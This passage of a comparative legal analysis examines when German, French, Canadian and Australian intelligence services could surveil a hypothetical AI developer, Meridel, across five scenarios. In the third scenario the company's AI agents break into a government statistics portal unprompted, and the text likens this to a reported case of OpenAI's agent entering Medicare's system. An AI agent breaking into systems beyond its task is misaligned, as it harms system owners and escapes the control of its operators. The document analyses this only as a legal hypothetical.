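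In any of the four countries, the minister could simply telephone Meridel's chief executive and ask.

### Case 2: a foreign state has recruited an employee

An engineer on Meridel's training team has begun copying files about the company's unreleased model on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. In all four countries, the domestic intelligence service may investigate. The countries differ in who approves the surveillance, how much access investigators may have to the model, and how they may use what they learn.

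#### Who approves the surveillance

In Germany, the BfV could tap the engineer's phone under the G 10 Act if the Interior Ministry ordered it and the G 10 Commission approved. Under the cabinet's version of the reform, the Independent Control Council takes over the Commission's functions and must approve intrusive measures in advance, according to Großwald. The adopted law also lets the BfV read data from devices, monitor encrypted messages and search computers remotely, beck-aktuell reports.

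Schantz points out that the Constitutional Court allows an intelligence service to search someone's computer remotely only if there are specific signs of a danger to an especially important interest and the police could not help in time. An engineer about to send the model weights abroad tonight might meet that test, but one who has only had several lunches with a foreign diplomat would not.

France's DGSI would cite foreign interference, and the Prime Minister would decide after hearing the CNCTR. Canada's CSIS would need the public safety minister's approval and then a warrant from a Federal Court judge under Section 21 of its Act. In Australia, the Attorney-General decides alone. An Australian computer warrant brings investigators closest to the model, because it can cover Meridel's whole training cluster even though nobody suspects Meridel itself.

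#### When a foreign intelligence service joins in

The engineer's contact may live abroad, where the BND could already be watching them. If the contact travelled to Munich for a meeting, the July draft would let the BND keep watching them inside Germany for 72 hours. The civil rights group GFF objects that such rules blur the separation between the foreign and domestic services. The practical effect on Meridel would be small because the BND would be following the contact rather than the company, though it might learn what the engineer handed over.

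A different provision could give the BND much deeper access to the company. Suppose the engineer helped foreign hackers enter Meridel's servers. Schantz reports that the July draft would let the BND secretly collect traces of a cyberattack from the victim's computer systems, an idea he considers doubtful from the outset. If the adopted law kept the provision and it applies to victims in Germany, the BND could secretly examine a German developer's servers. It could search only for traces of the attack, but these might be in the same logs that record Meridel's training runs.

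The July draft would also let the BND delete data that hackers had stolen, even without making a backup. Schantz objects that if nobody consulted the victim first, they might lose the data for good. Meridel would normally still have its own copy of the model, and deletion would at least leave the BND with no stolen copy to study.

#### May the agency keep and report what it learns about the model?

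Suppose the investigators find a presentation on the engineer's laptop that contains the three-month figure. The figure is evidence of what the foreign state may now know, so each service could record it in its damage assessment. Passing it to officials who only want to follow AI progress is harder to justify. No court in the four countries is known to have ruled on that question, so the answers below are interpretations of the statutes.

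French law is probably the most permissive about keeping the figure. A service may use hacked data for any of the Code's seven purposes, so the DGSI could report the figure to the government as information about a major scientific interest. A strict CNCTR might object that the economic purpose has the same limits here as in the first case.

In Australia, ASIO could report the figure more easily than it could justify copying it. The presentation is relevant to the investigation only because the spy took it. But once ASIO has a copy, its head can tell the minister for industry the figure if he or she decides that the national interest requires it.

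Canada's CSIS may collect only what is strictly necessary for its investigation. It could keep the figure if it helped explain why the foreign state wanted the files or how much harm the theft had done. If the engineer's colleagues later mentioned that the next model would take only two months, CSIS would have trouble justifying keeping that.

The German position is the least certain. The BfV may tell the Interior Ministry what the spy obtained, but a report to the economics ministry on Meridel's pace would serve none of the BfV's tasks. But many of the German limits on sharing protect personal data, and a sentence about development times contains none. Oversight may have the same gap. Schantz criticises the July draft for letting the Control Council supervise the BND only when the BND processes personal data, instead of supervising the legality of its work in general. A note about Meridel's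 research that named nobody might therefore receive less scrutiny than a note with trivial personal details about the engineer.

The BfV would share the engineer's name more widely than the figure. *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* explains that the BfV shares information on people it has investigated with the domestic services of the German states through a common database, NADIS. The BfV could also warn Meridel. Section 51 of the July draft allows it to give a company personal data to protect the company against espionage, so it could probably name the engineer. CSIS would first need a separate legal ground.

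A company that knows who the spy is can tell the agencies exactly which files that person opened. The BfV would probably get a better account of the model this way than from the engineer's phone. But the account would cover only one theft, and the three-month figure would be out of date as soon as Meridel's research sped up again.

### Case 3: the company's AI agents have broken into a public system

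While researching health spending, Meridel's agents break into a government statistics portal, much as OpenAI's agent broke into Medicare's. Nobody told them to, and no foreign state is involved.

But for the first few days, nobody outside Meridel knows this. An unexplained intrusion into a government server may look like foreign espionage, so a security service could start investigating in good faith. CSIS, for instance, needs only reasonable grounds to suspect a threat. A service would be more likely to mistake the intrusion for foreign espionage if the agents had worked through rented servers abroad.

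Schantz gives a similar warning about the BND's new power to strike back at hackers. An attack may come through the hijacked computer of an uninvolved party, such as a hospital, and the BND's response could damage that computer. The July draft would apparently also let an automated system decide whether an attack was under way and respond by deleting data or redirecting traffic. Schantz considers this irresponsible, because finding out who is behind an attack is the hard part. Such a German system might act against Meridel's agents before any official knew that they came from Munich.

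Once investigators trace the agents to Meridel, the German services have little reason to continue. The BfV handles extremism, espionage and other deliberate threats, while the police are mainly responsible for averting other dangers. The Bundesrat has also approved a separate law with new powers against cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). But even a broad power to ward off an attack is a weak basis for studying the attacker's research after the attack has ended.

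The Canadian and Australian services would probably have to stop too. Espionage and sabotage normally imply that somebody intended the act, and here nobody did. This is an interpretation, since neither country's legislators had in mind software that breaks into computers on its own. The case would be different if Meridel's managers had known what the AI agents were doing and let them carry on.

French law is less clear. The agents might break in again, so surveillance could serve to prevent an offence, as the Constitutional Council requires. The DGSI would still have to fit the incident into one of the seven purposes. National defence would apply if the portal belonged to the armed forces, but none of the purposes clearly covers a break-in at a portal for health statistics.

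The government could still learn a lot without investigating Meridel, because it owns the server that the agents entered. Its technicians could reconstruct how the agents found the weakness, how many attempts they needed and what they did when an attempt failed. This would be direct evidence of an unreleased model's hacking ability. It would not reveal the three-month figure, because a model can be very good at finding flaws in old web servers without speeding up research.

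Officials would depend on Meridel to explain how the agents came to do this. In Germany and France, the company might have to report the incident to the European AI Office, if the incident counted as serious and the AI Act covered the internal model. Canada and Australia have no AI law in force that would require a report.

### Case 4: the company is the subsidiary of a foreign developer

An American developer now owns Meridel. The subsidiary is still separately incorporated and still has 400 staff, but it uses the same internal model as its parent company in San Francisco. The minister asks the same question as in the first case.

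The parent laboratory in San Francisco is a foreign company, so a foreign intelligence agency may collect information about its progress if the subject fits the agency's mandate. All four countries therefore give their agencies more freedom to find out how fast the parent is working than they would to find out the same about Meridel if it were independent.

Of the four countries, Canada distinguishes most clearly between Meridel and its parent. The foreign or defence minister could request intelligence on the parent, and CSIS could apply for a warrant to intercept the parent's communications in Canada. CSE could target the parent abroad under a ministerial authorisation approved by the Intelligence Commissioner. Either agency might read what Meridel wrote to its parent, but neither could tap Meridel's accounts to obtain the rest of the correspondence.

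In Germany, Meridel keeps its protection as long as its managers run it from Munich. If the parent made all the real decisions in San Francisco, a court might conclude that Meridel was no longer a domestic company, although its staff in Germany would still be protected. The BND could intercept the parent's communications abroad if the Control Council approved it beforehand. The interception would have to serve foreign or security policy and could not be used to help German competitors.

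The July draft treats foreign ownership as a reason for suspicion in the telecommunications industry. Schantz describes a power to break secretly into the systems of foreign-controlled telecommunications providers in Germany. The power rests on the assumption that the foreign parent would tell its subsidiary not to cooperate with the BND. Schantz writes that this covers most German providers, including O2 and Vodafone, and asks whether it unlawfully discriminates against companies from other EU countries. An AI developer is not a telecommunications provider, so the provision should not apply to Meridel. A future legislature could extend the assumption to foreign-owned AI companies, but the same objection about discrimination would apply.

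French law does not distinguish between companies by ownership, so Meridel has the same protection inside France whether it is independent or owned by a parent company. Outside France, the Prime Minister could let the DGSE use bulk interception to watch the parent as an organisation. The DGSE would have to discard most exchanges between French telephone numbers or internet addresses, but it could keep messages between Meridel and San Francisco.

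In Australia, selling Meridel to Americans could make its research easier for ASIO to see. ASIO could seek a foreign intelligence warrant to collect information about the parent, and the Attorney-General could allow a search of computers in Sydney. As the Act is worded, those could be Meridel's own computers, as long as the parent was the real subject. Because the two companies use the same internal model, a log about the parent's research would reveal much the same about Meridel's. No court has tested this reading, and the Attorney-General could attach conditions to the warrant to protect Meridel.

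The Australian or Canadian government would be very unlikely to spy on a laboratory in a close ally's territory for this purpose. But the same provisions would apply if the parent company were in Beijing, and the agencies might well use them in that case.

### Case 5: the company agrees to show its model

Meridel is independent again and offers to let the government examine its unreleased model. Consent removes the need for a warrant, but an intelligence agency still needs a mandate that covers what it receives. The simplest recipient is therefore a civilian or technical body: the BSI in Germany, INESIA in France, or the AI Safety Institute in Canada or Australia.

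Information can pass from there to an intelligence service most easily in Australia and France. No specific statute stops the Australian institute from passing test results to ASIO or ASD, although the recipient's own mandate still applies. In France, Article L863-2 of the Internal Security Code covers only information that a service strictly needs, but a lawyer could argue that the DGSI needs to know how valuable the model is to protect it. Whether this justifies one briefing or monthly briefings is open to interpretation.

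In Canada, CSIS would have to show that keeping the results was strictly necessary to investigate a threat. CSE might get closer to the model if Meridel invited it to protect the company's servers, but CSE could not report on the research.

German companies already talk to the intelligence services about espionage, and the BDI wants a permanent, confidential forum where both sides can compare what they know about attacks. Meridel could use such a forum to explain why foreign services might want its model, and the three-month figure would make the reason very clear. The BfV could retain that figure as a reason to protect the company. A standing agreement to send progress reports to the BfV would have no clear basis in the agency's tasks, and a similar agreement with the BND would have an even weaker one. In the United States, by contrast, the executive order of June 2026 explicitly gave the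 NSA a role in examining models whose developers agree to it.

Testing the model shows officials what it can currently do, but not how long Meridel took to build it. The three-month figure comes from the company's records and from conversations with its researchers. To get it, a government would have to ask for the development history as well as access to the model, and Meridel might agree to one and refuse the other.

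### The results compared

The table shows whether an intelligence agency could obtain information about the company or its model in each case. A dagger (†) marks an answer that rests on interpretation rather than settled law. In the last column, the dagger applies only to whether an intelligence agency may receive the test results, because the company can certainly agree to a test by a civilian or technical body.

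| Country | 1. Interest in progress only | 2. Recruited employee | 3. AI agents break into a public system | 4. Foreign developer's subsidiary | 5. Company agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Barred | Possible with authorisation | Barred once the cause is known† | Subsidiary barred; parent possible with authorisation† | Possible by consent† |
| France | Unclear† | Possible with authorisation | Unclear† | Subsidiary unclear†; parent possible with authorisation† | Possible by consent† |
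| Canada | Barred | Possible with authorisation | Barred once the cause is known† | Subsidiary barred; parent possible with authorisation | Possible by consent† |
| Australia | Barred | Possible with authorisation | Barred once the cause is known† | Subsidiary barred as a subject; parent possible with authorisation† | Possible by consent† |

### Why France and Canada differ

The French answers are less certain because French law starts from the reason for surveillance, while Canadian law on foreign intelligence starts from the target. A French service may ask for permission to surveil any target if it can connect its request to one of seven broad purposes. The limits then come from proportionality, the CNCTR's opinion and the Prime Minister's decision. A government lawyer in Paris therefore has to build an argument and see whether the CNCTR accepts it, while one in Ottawa can find the answer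 within minutes by looking Meridel up in the company register.

The French approach adapts more easily to a new technology. AI became a major scientific interest without anyone having to amend the list of purposes. But a company cannot tell from the statute where the limit is, particularly when the commission keeps its doctrine secret.

Canada's rule is predictable but crude. It protects a subsidiary incorporated in Canada even if a hostile state controls it, but does not protect a foreign engineer on a temporary permit from CSIS. The rule applies only to foreign intelligence, so in the spy case a judge can let CSIS see almost as much at Meridel as the DGSI could.

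### Why Germany and Australia differ

An independent Meridel gets much the same protection from foreign intelligence collection in Germany and Australia, but for different reasons. Article 19(3) of the German Basic Law lets a company hold fundamental rights in its own name, and the Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that violates them. The court's rulings matter more because German intelligence law has been untidy. *Das Recht der Nachrichtendienste*, written after the 2020 judgment, described it as fragmented, opaque and without a consistent concept.

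The Australian Acts protect people, and companies benefit because the definition of "permanent resident" includes companies. Parliament can change that definition or add exceptions by ordinary legislation, as it did in 2021 for Australians who act for a foreign power. An Australian government that wanted ASIO to follow domestic AI research would mainly need a majority in both houses. A German government would also need a majority, but would then have to defend the law before a court that has already ruled out surveillance inside Germany without specific grounds.

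Because the Australian rules focus on people, they also depend more on conduct. If Meridel were training a dangerous model with a reckless partner overseas, a minister might let ASD collect intelligence on Meridel because of the risk to people's safety, even if nobody had committed a crime or worked for a foreign state. In Germany, the model's danger alone would not weaken Meridel's status as a domestic company. The BND could monitor the overseas partner, but it would have to filter out Meridel's side of the conversation unless the messages pointed to a considerable danger to life or to the country's security.
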